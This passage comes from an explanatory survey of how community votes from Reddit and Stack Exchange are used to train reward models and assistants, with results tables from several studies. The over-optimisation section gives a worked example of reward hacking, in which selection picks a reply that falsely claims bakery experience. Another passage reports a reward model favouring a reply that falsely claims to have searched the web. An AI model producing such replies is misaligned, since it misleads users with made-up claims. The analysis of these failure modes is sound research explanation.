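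To compare the language models, Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the subreddit, the question and two replies, and asked which reply would get more upvotes there. In the table, the third column of figures shows how often the model given subreddit names beat an ordinary DPO model without them. The last column shows how often the replies it wrote when given the name of a random subreddit from the same group beat its normal replies. All figures are percentages.

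| Group | Reward model accuracy, no name | Reward model accuracy, with name | Wins with name against no name | Wins with random name against right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

The reward models' results are roughly consistent with norms mattering more than topic. Including the subreddit's name raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in science, where the question usually reveals the topic, and by about one point in politics and gender, where communities disagree about values. History gained 1.1 points, but its test set has only 714 pairs, so the gain is about eight more pairs judged correctly.

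All of these gains are small. A reward model predicts votes almost as well without the subreddit's name as with it. Either the subreddits in each group agree about most comments, or the model can infer the subreddit from the post. Kumar and colleagues favour the second explanation and tested a version of it on their language models. They trained a classifier to identify the subreddit from the question, and found that the advantage of models given the subreddit's name shrank as the classifier's confidence in the correct subreddit increased.

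The effect is statistically significant but tiny, with a coefficient of −0.0234 per unit of log probability. If the classifier's probability for the correct subreddit rises from 10% to nearly 100%, the named model's chance of winning falls by about 1.3 percentage points (assuming natural logarithms and a chance near 50%). Guessing the subreddit from the question therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason the names help so little. Shared preferences are a plausible alternative, and so is noise in the votes, which no name could help a model predict.

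The names had more effect on the language models' replies. GPT-4 preferred replies written with the right name in every group, most clearly in history and politics. A random name made replies worse. In finance, replies written with a random name won almost 48% of the comparisons, so those communities' tastes must be fairly similar, at least as GPT-4 judges them.

Human judges gave more mixed results than GPT-4. Kumar and colleagues recruited Reddit users who resembled the members of eight subreddits, such as women for AskWomen, and asked them which reply would get more upvotes there. The recruits chose the reply from the model given subreddit names 46.5% of the time and the other reply 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The difference was largest in Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%), while the history subreddits showed no clear benefit, despite the large win rate from GPT-4. Many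 recruits weren't regular members of the subreddit they judged, and even those who were had to guess how other members would vote.

These comparisons measure fit with a community rather than helpfulness. The guidelines told annotators to ignore their own preferences and to treat factual errors as minor. In one example from Conservative, a user asks for news sources that are right about 90% of the time. The model without names recommends CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, among others. The model with names suggests *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News, and the annotators unanimously expected that reply to get more upvotes. Neither reply gives any evidence that its sources are accurate, which is what the user asked for.

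Someone who asks an assistant the same question usually hasn't named a community. A developer could guess one from the wording, but the assistant might then give a stranger the answer that a particular political group likes. Leaving out the names lowers a reward model's accuracy on the votes in ComPRed by only about a point, so pooling subreddits is probably better for a general assistant. The choice of communities to pool matters more. The Stack Exchange results suggest that a developer can safely leave out many topics, while the gap between forums suggests choosing communities whose members reward the kind of answer that the assistant's users want.

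## Community votes as a first training stage before annotator comparisons

Preference model pre-training (PMP) trains a model first on community votes and then on annotator comparisons, which can correct some of what the model learned from the votes. Results from Askell and colleagues in 2021, and newer ones from WorldPM, suggest that training on votes first helps, especially when annotator comparisons are scarce. But most of the votes in these experiments came from Stack Exchange, so we know less about what Reddit votes contribute.

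### From web text to votes to comparisons

Askell and colleagues trained language models in three stages. First, the models learned to predict text, using 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. Next, they trained on public preference data, with 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. The last stage, called fine-tuning, used the small dataset that the developer cares about.

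Stack Exchange supplies about 70% of the pairs and Reddit only about 13%. The Wikipedia pairs come from edits rather than votes. When an editor undoes suspected vandalism, the restored passage counts as better than the vandalised one. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build values into language models, is therefore not quite right to describe the whole mixture as based on upvotes.

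Askell and colleagues measured the benefit of this middle stage by fine-tuning models with and without it on seven datasets and comparing their accuracy. One dataset contains pairs of summaries that trained workers ranked. In another, HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of an event. The other five are about ethics, with questions such as whether an action is morally acceptable or which of two scenarios is more pleasant.

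With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the mixture clearly improved average accuracy for models with more than about 1 billion parameters, but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, though less. A threshold of about 1 billion parameters is low by current standards, since even the smallest model in WorldPM has 1.5 billion. Each of the three sources also helped on its own, often on datasets that were very different from it.

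### Good and bad comments instead of ranked ones

The usual way to train on a pair of comments is to make the model score the more popular one higher. Askell and colleagues got better results when they first converted each ranked pair into two "binary" pairs. Suppose comment A tells the home baker that her dough needed longer to rise, comment B recommends another brand of flour, and A has more upvotes. The pair A > B becomes:

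- "GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A"
- "BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B"

Each new pair contains the same comment twice, with a different label in front, so the model never compares comment A with comment B. It could score A 1 with the right label and 0 with the wrong one, and score B 5 with the right label and 4 with the wrong one. Both pairs would be in the correct order, even though B scores higher than A with either label. The model has to learn what popular comments have in common, but it doesn't have to put all comments on one scale.

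The binary format discards information. A comment with 20 upvotes is labeled "good" if it was paired with a comment that had 5 and "bad" if it was paired with one that had 90, but the model sees only one comment at a time. Still, the binary format beat ordinary ranked training by about 5 percentage points on average after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and by about 2 points after 5,000. The advantage varied considerably between tests. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because each pair becomes two binary examples and one pass through the data therefore takes twice as many steps.

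The result surprised some of the researchers. Their explanation is that a model trained on ranked pairs learns a detailed ordering that fine-tuning may then have to undo, while a model that has only learned to tell good comments from bad ones has less to unlearn. For example, Reddit voters might put a witty answer above a thorough one and a thorough one above a cautious one. If annotators prefer the reverse, a model that has learned the voters' order starts at a disadvantage.

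Askell and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data. They made 676 symbols from pairs of capital letters, such as AC and PQ, and ranked them at random. They made four scrambled versions by making 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, which affected roughly 3%, 11%, 38% and 85% of the symbols. They also made a binary dataset that showed only whether each symbol was in the top or bottom half of the original ranking. They trained a separate model on each of the five datasets and then fine-tuned each model on the original ranking.

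The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more fine-tuning data the model needed. Beyond some level of scrambling, the first stage was worse than none. The binary dataset worked about as well as the ranking with 40 swaps, so it was less useful than a nearly correct ranking but more useful than a very wrong one.

This is good evidence that learning a conflicting order can do harm. It is weaker evidence for the binary format, because the binary labels came from the original ranking and so never contradicted the fine-tuning data. Labels made from Reddit votes reflect the voters' tastes, so if voters prefer witty answers to thorough ones, the converted pairs will tend to label the witty ones "good". A closer test would have converted one of the scrambled rankings to binary labels and compared the result with the unconverted version.

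### What happened with Reddit votes alone

An appendix describes an experiment that used only Reddit for the middle stage. It tests whether the model benefits from the votes themselves or just from reading more text. Askell and colleagues combined two losses:

total loss = λ × preference loss + μ × text-prediction loss on the better sequence

The preference loss is the usual one for reward models. The text-prediction loss trains the model to reproduce the better sequence in each pair word by word. Setting λ or μ to zero removes the corresponding loss. The researchers fine-tuned the resulting models on summaries and HellaSwag, and compared them with a model that skipped the Reddit stage.

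Training only on the preference loss helped when there were few fine-tuning pairs, but with more pairs the model ended up worse than one trained without the votes. Training only on text prediction made almost no difference. Training on both worked better than training on either alone or skipping the stage.

The votes contributed something, since text prediction by itself added almost nothing, but they were reliably useful only when the model also had to imitate the text. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on preferences alone picks up superficial cues, such as length or how often certain words occur, which don't carry over to other tasks. They saw the same pattern with Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, so the problem isn't specific to Reddit.

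They also fine-tuned two models on summaries, one after a Reddit stage and one after a Stack Exchange stage, and combined their predictions. They hoped the models would complement each other because their first stages had such different content. Combining them improved accuracy by only about half a percent. Perhaps training on the annotators' comparisons removed most of the differences between the models, or the models had learned much the same things from the two forums.

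### When a language model writes the worse comment

Askell and colleagues also tried replacing the worse comment in each Reddit pair with text from a language model of about 3 billion parameters, which they had trained to imitate the better comments.

The new pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to summaries, but results on the ethics tests were mixed. All the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries are machine-written, while the ethics datasets contain no machine-written text. The researchers therefore suspect that the new pairs helped mainly where the fine-tuning data also contained machine-written text.

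These pairs also depend less on votes than the original ones. Votes still determine which comment to keep, but the model could often pick the "better" text by recognising that a person wrote it. That skill helps on HellaSwag, where only the wrong answers are machine-written, but it helps much less in choosing between two assistant replies, because a language model wrote both.

Developers still make such pairs. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a model that writes supportive replies to Reddit posts about mental health. Its first round of preference training uses 4,390 pairs. Some contain two comments from the same thread, and others rank one of the top two human comments above the model's own reply. These pairs train the policy directly rather than a reward model, but a further round of preference training again follows with another source of feedback.

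### From summaries to an assistant

None of the seven datasets in the 2021 experiments measures whether people like an assistant's replies. Five are about ethics, so the average depends heavily on questions that most users rarely ask. The summary dataset comes closest, because people compared two pieces of writing made for a purpose. But a summary can be checked against the article, and its reader hasn't asked for help with a problem.

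In 2022, Bai and colleagues used the method to train an actual assistant. They trained all their reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on the mixture of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia data before using any crowdworker comparisons. For most experiments, they then fine-tuned the models on about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, far more than the 500 or 5,000 pairs in the earlier tests.

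For reward models fine-tuned only on helpfulness, they summarised the results in a formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 80,000 comparisons, should therefore predict about 72% of the crowdworkers' choices. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point. After training on millions of votes, the models could still learn more from the crowdworkers' comparisons.

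The helpfulness models' scores were also well calibrated. When two replies differed by 1 point, for example, the formula for reward models predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and the crowdworkers' choices closely matched such predictions. But the crowdworkers' choices are an imperfect standard, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time on roughly 320 examples. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

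On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was right 86% of the time, while another research group had reported an average of 75% for people. The reward model's three most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst, somebody asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have searched the web and gives a polished explanation with errors, and the reward model scored this reply much higher.

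Forum votes might have encouraged this mistake, since "I don't know" seldom earns upvotes. Crowdworkers could have encouraged it too, because Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to check many facts and noticed that they often preferred replies with broken links. The researchers point out that people wrote the bad reply, whereas the crowdworkers compared only text from language models.

In one test, crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution that this may not reflect its performance on real tasks. These results show that developers can build a good assistant this way, but every reward model went through the vote stage, so the results don't show how much the votes contributed.

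### Fifteen million Stack Exchange votes

WorldPM compares reward models trained with and without a first stage on community votes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of three public datasets, one starting from an ordinary Qwen2.5 language model and the other from a model already trained on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The table shows their percent accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE-Human, after adjusting for length and formatting.

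| Fine-tuning data | 7B, no votes | 7B, votes first | 72B, no votes | 72B, votes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons) | 63.32 | 64.93 | 64.76 | 66.68 |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 63.22 | 63.86 | 65.12 | 66.94 |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 66.18 | 66.78 | 68.14 | 68.93 |

The votes helped in all six cases, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. For both model sizes, the gain was largest with HelpSteer2 and smallest with RLHFlow, as we'd expect if votes mainly make up for a shortage of comparisons. The smallest gains are close to the margin of error for a test of this size, but the evidence is stronger because both copies were tested on the same pairs and all six differences were in the same direction.

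Votes weren't a full substitute for comparisons, however. The 7B model trained on 15 million votes and then HelpSteer2 reached 64.93%, while the one trained only on RLHFlow reached 66.18%. The RLHFlow model also scored higher at 72B. A developer who already has several hundred thousand good comparisons therefore has less to gain from votes than one with only a few thousand.

The gains were often larger on tests where one reply contains a mistake. With HelpSteer2, the vote stage raised the 7B model's accuracy from 78.87% to 86.60% on OffsetBias, which contains well-written replies that are wrong or off-topic. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 88.02% to 96.44%. A few results got worse, including one on following exact instructions, which fell from 58.81% to 57.34%. The paper's claimed gains above 5% and 10% are relative, so a rise from 69.94% to 77.17% on mathematics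 problems appears as 10.33%.

Many of the largest gains are in areas where developers now have alternatives to reward models. Wang and colleagues note that developers can check mathematics and code with fixed rules, and many factual claims against retrieved documents. Reward models are still needed where no rule can identify the better reply, such as when two correct explanations differ in tone or detail. The votes helped less on PPE-Human, which includes many such choices.

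The researchers also used the fine-tuned 7B models to pick the best of 64 replies to each prompt. With HelpSteer2, the vote stage raised the chosen replies' scores from 65.88 to 70.27 on Arena Hard and from 43.73 to 46.29 on Alpaca Eval. With RLHFlow, the Arena Hard score rose by about two points, but the Alpaca Eval score fell from 53.24 to 50.97. Wang and colleagues suggest that a dataset as large and good as RLHFlow leaves less room for improvement.

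Fine-tuning versions of the 72B model that had seen 5, 10 or 15 million pairs ranked by votes showed that much of the benefit had appeared by 5 million. After that, accuracy on questions with checkable answers improved most consistently, while results that depend on taste fluctuated but were generally better with more votes.

All of these votes came from Stack Exchange. When Wang and colleagues compared the forums directly, Reddit votes gave the worst results on PPE-Human, but that doesn't show how useful they would be before fine-tuning. The Reddit-only experiment from 2021 suggests they can help, at least with summaries and HellaSwag.

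### WorldPM's "binary" method is ordinary ranked training

Wang and colleagues write that they follow the binary method from 2021, but in their formulas they pair two different answers to the same question and train the model to give a higher score to the one with more net votes. Nothing in their description corresponds to the "GOOD" and "BAD" labels. By the 2021 definition, their method is ranked training, the version that had transferred less well.

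The mismatch is probably just terminology. WorldPM records each preference as 0 or 1, depending on which of two replies won, so "binary" is a natural name for it. Askell and colleagues also use the word loosely, calling ordinary ranked pairs "binary comparisons" in one passage.

WorldPM's results therefore don't support the conversion to "good" and "bad" pairs. If anything, they show that a developer can skip it. Wang and colleagues also don't describe using a text-prediction loss. Training on ranked votes alone still improved most of their results, although the 2021 experiments found that votes transferred poorly without such a loss.

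One possible reason is that Stack Exchange answers are fairly similar to assistant replies, while forum answers have little in common with HellaSwag questions. In the experiment with symbols, a nearly correct ranking worked better than the binary version. If Stack Exchange voters rank answers in roughly the same order as annotators would, later training on annotator comparisons has little to correct. But Qwen2.5 is also much newer than Anthropic's 2021 language models and may be less prone to learning superficial cues. Only training on the same votes in both formats could distinguish between these explanations.

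### Training a policy with the improved reward model

Wang and colleagues also tested the vote stage by training policies. They fine-tuned two 72B reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one of them after the vote stage, and used each to train the language model QwQ-32B. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies and the reward model scores them. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then turns each score into a relative one:

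relative reward = (score − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores in the group

If four replies score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.9, so the best reply gets a relative reward of 1.6 and the worst gets −1.1. Training makes replies with positive relative rewards more likely and those with negative ones less likely, and it penalizes the model for moving too far from the original.

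| Test of the trained policy | No votes | Votes first |
|---|---|---|
| In-house: mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 |
| In-house: programming | 56.63 | 64.51 |
| In-house: question answering | 70.32 | 71.42 |
| In-house: creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 |
| In-house: instruction following | 61.19 | 66.22 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 |
| Alpaca Eval | 90.90 | 91.04 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 |

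The policy improved on all eight tests. The notable in-house gains of 4% to 8% reported in the paper's summary match the differences for programming, creative writing and instruction following. Scores rose by only 2.3 points in mathematics and 1.1 points in question answering. The gains on Alpaca Eval and MT-Bench were tiny.

The gain in creative writing is the most relevant to taste. But the in-house tests follow Arena Hard's method, so a language model probably judged the stories. If that judge's instructions favoured concise replies, as Arena Hard's do, some of the gain could come from brevity. A blind comparison by users, like the one Frick and colleagues ran on Chatbot Arena, would be better evidence that people find the new policy more helpful.

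### A better start doesn't require the same preferences

These gains don't show that voters and annotators agree, because fine-tuning can reverse what a model learned from the votes. In an extreme case, a developer could reverse every label in 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and train a reward model to prefer the answers that voters liked less. If a model trained on the original labels predicted 63% of users' choices on Chatbot Arena, this one might predict only 37%.

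The reversed model could still be an excellent starting point. The last layer of a reward model computes its score from a list of features of the reply:

r = w · h

Here h holds the features, such as signs of a factual error or a missing step, and w holds a weight for each one. A model that reliably prefers wrong answers has to be able to recognise them, so fine-tuning would mostly need to change w to −w, which could take far fewer comparisons than learning the features from scratch. In practice, it would probably change only some of the weights.

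This is consistent with the experiment with symbols, where a badly scrambled ranking did more harm than good because the symbols had no features in common. The model could not use AC's position to place PQ, so it learned nothing useful from a wrong ranking. Forum answers do share many features, and a model that has learned to detect a broken line of code can use that skill whatever length the annotators prefer.

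The middle stage can also help when its data contain no votes. The Wikipedia pairs improved results even on ethics questions, although they only show which passages editors restored. *CodePMP* (2024) applies preference model pre-training to program code. This stage raised a 7B reward model's accuracy on a test of code preferences from 69.1% to 76.2%, and reduced the number of examples that reward models needed for two tests of logical reasoning.

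In WorldPM, too, training on more Stack Exchange votes soon stopped improving the models' direct predictions of Chatbot Arena choices, but fine-tuning the models trained on more votes generally gave better results. The extra votes must have taught the models something that only became useful after fine-tuning on annotator comparisons.

Developers who replace votes with another first stage still collect many human judgements afterwards. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning such a model on 150,000 manually labelled examples, each with three replies ranked from best to worst. Wang and colleagues similarly expect that, on matters of taste, better ways of collecting and modelling people's preferences will improve reward models more than additional votes would.

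## Training language models on upvotes

Training an assistant directly on forum votes leaves its scores on standard tests about the same or slightly better. Training on nine thousand annotator comparisons can improve them as much, and training on GPT-4's judgements can improve them far more. WorldPM's assistant improved on all eight tests, but the reward model used to train it had learned from Alibaba's own preference data after the votes, which could correct for voters' tastes in a way that votes alone can't.

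### One assistant, fourteen datasets

The best evidence comes from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained copies of the assistant TÜLU 2 13B on 14 preference datasets (counting two versions of one of them). TÜLU 2 13B is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had learned to follow instructions from example replies but had no preference training.

DPO, the method used in the ComPO study, trains the language model directly on pairs of comments. When votes are the labels, the model learns to write more like the higher-scoring comment in each pair.

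Two of the datasets are based on votes. One is a random sample of 500,000 pairs from SHP-2, which mixes Reddit with Stack Exchange, so its result doesn't reflect Reddit alone. The other is 500,000 pairs from a separate Stack Exchange collection. The remaining datasets come from annotators, Chatbot Arena visitors or language models.

Ivison and colleagues tested each copy on 11 benchmarks in six groups: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The truthfulness test checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some instruction-following tests make demands that can be checked, such as writing more than 400 words, and in others a language model compares replies. The average in the table covers all six groups, and higher is better for every score.

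| Training data | Who judged | Pairs | Truthfulness | Coding | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.6 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Reddit and Stack Exchange voters | 500,000 | 62.2 | 40.3 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange voters | 500,000 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 60.3 | 46.5 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
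| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Visitors | 20,465 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Visitors | 34,269 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Nectar | A language model | 180,099 | 68.2 | 43.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Stack Exchange came sixth of the 14 and SHP-2 tied for ninth. SHP-2's gain of 0.1 over no preference training is too small to be meaningful, particularly as the table gives only one result per dataset. HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, did slightly better than either set of votes with about one fiftieth of the pairs. But training on annotators' judgments doesn't always help. Another set of 9,686 human comparisons, from the AlpacaFarm project, lowered the average to 56.2.

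Training on SHP-2 raised truthfulness by 5.6 points and lowered coding by 4.8, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the average. The same pattern is stronger for Stack Exchange, which is odd for a collection of sites best known for programming. Neither set of votes changed factual knowledge by more than 0.3 points, and no other dataset changed it by more than a point. Ivison and colleagues therefore conclude that this kind of training mostly affects style and behaviour in conversation and teaches a model few new facts.

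Truthfulness might improve because voters downvote popular myths, or because they upvote a careful tone, which also scores well on this test. We can't determine from the scores which explanation is right.

### Does the ranking measure helpfulness?

The lowest averages belong to the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which record what users of assistants chose. This suggests that the average is a poor measure of what people find helpful. Training on the 2023 set lowered only the safety score, from 91.8 to 67.3. The factual knowledge score stayed the same, and the other four rose. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic replies. The volunteers may also vote against refusals, which would lower the safety score because one of its two benchmarks tests whether a model refuses malicious requests.

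Without the safety group, the 2023 Chatbot Arena set would average 52.2 over the other five groups, ahead of Stack Exchange at 50.8 and SHP-2 at 50.2. UltraFeedback would still lead with 54.8. GPT-4's labels therefore do better than votes with or without the safety group, but whether Reddit's votes rank above Chatbot Arena's depends on how much weight safety gets.

Instruction following is probably the closest of the six groups to helpfulness, because it includes direct comparisons of replies to ordinary requests. Training on votes raised scores in this group only slightly, with SHP-2 adding 1.4 points and Stack Exchange 0.4, compared with 6.6 for the 2023 Chatbot Arena set and 8.6 for UltraFeedback. Some of UltraFeedback's lead may arise because GPT-4 supplied its labels, and a GPT-4 judge is likely to agree with them. The Chatbot Arena figure doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that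 training on assistant users' choices improves instruction following more than training on forum votes does.

UltraFeedback and HelpSteer both contain separate ratings for different qualities of each reply. Ivison and colleagues averaged these ratings to decide which reply was better. When they used UltraFeedback's single overall score instead, the trained model's score dropped from 61.0 to 60.3. They think rating each quality separately gives better labels. A Reddit score instead combines votes that people cast for accuracy, agreement or a good joke.

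They also tested whether the quality of the replies matters by training on UltraFeedback replies from strong, middling and weak language models, with 10,000 prompts for each group. The averages were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. The choice of which reply to prefer seems to matter more than how good the replies are. Language models wrote all of these replies, though, so the result may not extend to Reddit comments.

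### Letting the policy write its own replies

With DPO, the policy learns from comments that people wrote, which may look nothing like its own replies. Ivison and colleagues therefore also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the policy on its own replies, as scored by a reward model. Votes still determine the scores, but the policy no longer trains on the comments themselves.

To make the comparison fair, they cut the larger datasets to UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs. SHP-2 wasn't among the datasets they used here.

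| Training data (60,908 pairs) | DPO average | PPO average | DPO coding | PPO coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

Training on Stack Exchange votes lowered the coding score without PPO, but with PPO it raised the score slightly above the 45.1 measured before training, so the votes can't fully explain the loss. A policy that imitates forum answers may pick up habits that break programs, such as giving a fragment of code with a remark about the rest, while a reward model trained on the same answers can still recognise working code. The same might be true of Reddit comments, but nobody has reported an equivalent PPO run on SHP-2.

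Training on 500,000 Stack Exchange pairs instead of the smaller sample of 60,908 raised DPO's average score from 56.7 to 57.8. The extra votes moved the assistant further toward what voters preferred, which raised its truthfulness score from 56.2 to 67.4 but made it worse at coding and instruction following. Without the gain in truthfulness, the average would have fallen.

Ivison and colleagues then built a larger reward model dataset by adding Stack Exchange votes, annotator comparisons and other preference data to UltraFeedback. A 13B reward model trained on the mixture scored 79.8 on RewardBench, up from 61.0 with UltraFeedback alone. But the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 of the policy trained with the UltraFeedback reward model. For a 70B reward model, the mixture lowered the score on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which are mostly about code, from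 74.8 to 65.9. Ivison and colleagues suspect the cause is noise in the Stack Exchange votes, which a larger model has more capacity to fit, but they didn't test this by removing the votes.

This agrees with what Frick and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena, where a higher RewardBench score didn't mean a better policy.

### Early attempts to maximise upvotes

Before DPO became common, researchers used Reddit votes as a reward mainly to test new training methods. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov et al., 2022) trained GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, on 4 million Reddit comments. Comments with a positive score got a reward of 10, and those with a negative score got 0. A comment with a score of 3 therefore got the same reward as one with 3,000, so the model got a higher reward for avoiding downvotes but nothing extra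 for writing an outstanding answer.

Their method, ILQL, learns entirely from existing comments. One model learns to imitate them. Another estimates, at each point in a comment, the eventual reward from writing a particular next word (Q) and the reward to expect from that point in general (V). When the policy writes, it adjusts the imitating model's probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (Q − V))

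If β is 1 and a word's Q exceeds V by 1, the word's probability is multiplied by 2.7, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Because no Redditors voted on the new comments, Snell and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether a comment would end up positive. It gave comments from plain imitation an average reward of 4.87, which means it predicted that about half of them would be positive. Imitating only upvoted comments raised the average to 7.06, and ILQL raised it to 9.83. A second ILQL policy, trained on the predictor's outputs instead of real votes, reached the maximum of 10. That score isn't evidence of how readers would respond, because the same predictor was used to train the policy and to score it.

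Snell and colleagues also ran the policies through a toxicity filter, which gave 0 for a harmless comment, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a toxic one. Plain imitation of Reddit averaged −3.51. Both policies trained to maximise upvotes did worse, scoring −5.00 with no measurable variation, so the filter must have classed practically every comment they wrote as moderately toxic. The lack of variation suggests that these policies had settled on a narrow kind of comment.

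A policy trained only to avoid toxicity did much better on both counts, scoring 0 on the filter and 9.07 on predicted upvotes. Inoffensive comments seem to usually end up with positive scores on Reddit, but offensive ones can too.

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) also used Reddit replies to test a method that learns from existing text, called A-LoL. The method calculates an "advantage" for each reply, which is its reward minus the starting model's expected reward on the same prompt. If a reply gets 3.1 where the model would typically get 2.4, its advantage is 0.7, and training weights it accordingly. The method drops replies with a negative advantage.

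In their Reddit experiments, Baheti and colleagues summed several reward functions and reported improvements in fluency, safety and diversity despite noisy training data. Since the filter depends on these rewards, a developer could in principle apply it to unpopular comments as well as popular ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence for guiding a policy with several explicit goals than for guiding it with votes.

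### A win rate on Reddit questions

Google researchers later used SHP as their test of helpfulness. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) studied whether developers could save memory and time by training only added weights, less than 0.1% of the model's total, instead of the whole model.

Their reward models predicted SHP's labels well, with 83.2% accuracy when they trained the full model and 82.2% when they trained the added weights. A larger language model, PaLM 2 L, compared each policy's replies with a baseline's and picked the more helpful reply in each pair. The fully trained policy won 63.0% of the time and the one trained with added weights won 61.3%, compared with 50% for a version without reinforcement learning.

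This is good evidence that the cheaper method works about as well, but weak evidence that votes make an assistant more helpful. The experiment includes no policy trained on annotator comparisons, and the people who asked the questions didn't judge the answers. The judge was a language model, PaLM 2 L, which can't test whether a recipe works and may share some of the voters' preference for confident or entertaining replies. The researchers checked its judgments against human feedback on only 50 samples, too few to rule out such a preference.

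The size of the policy also mattered far more than the training method. The smallest fully trained model won only 5.9% of its comparisons, although its reward came from the same votes. A reward model can score a policy's answers by how much voters would like them, but it can't add knowledge that the policy lacks.

### How a fairly accurate reward model can mislead

Training a policy tests a reward model much harder than measuring its pairwise accuracy does, because training searches for replies that score highly. Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score even though the replies have stopped improving or are getting worse.

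Suppose an assistant writes ten possible replies to the home baker about her dense bread, and the reward model trained on votes scores them from 1 to 10. Across the first nine, true helpfulness rises with the score, from 10 to 90 out of 100. In the tenth, the assistant claims thirty years of experience in a bakery and blames the wrong ingredient. That reply scores 10, but its helpfulness is only 25.

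The reward model orders 38 of the 45 possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 84%, which is better than most of the reward models discussed so far. Now let the assistant draw several different replies at random and send whichever one has the highest score:

| Replies drawn | Average helpfulness of the one sent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 54.2 |
| 10 | 25.0 |

Choosing between two or three replies helps, because the false claim rarely comes up and the reward model is right about everything else. When choosing among ten, the assistant sends the false claim every time. The reward model's average score rises with each increase in the number of replies, so a developer who watched only the score would think the assistant was still improving.

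Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

objective = reward − β × distance from the starting model

A large β keeps the policy's replies close to those it would have written before this training, where the reward model is more likely to be reliable. When Ivison and colleagues lowered β with their 13B reward model, the policy's overall performance dropped sharply. With their 70B reward model, performance held up at a lower β.

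They also trained their best policy for three passes over the prompts instead of one. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge, kept rising, but its performance peaked after half a pass on checkable instructions and after one pass on school mathematics. These runs used GPT-4's labels, not votes, but like the bread example, they show that scores on a test that resembles the training signal can keep rising while other abilities decline.

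### Hearts from an assistant's own users

Reddit voters mostly judge human comments on somebody else's question. A company with a popular assistant can avoid both mismatches by collecting reactions to the assistant's replies from the people who asked. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for Meta AI, whose users can press on a reply and add a heart.

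Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, oversampling replies with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the data, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. Unlike Reddit voters, these users weren't choosing between replies to the same prompt. To test how much this mattered, the researchers took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single-reply labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking replies than one trained on the full pairs.

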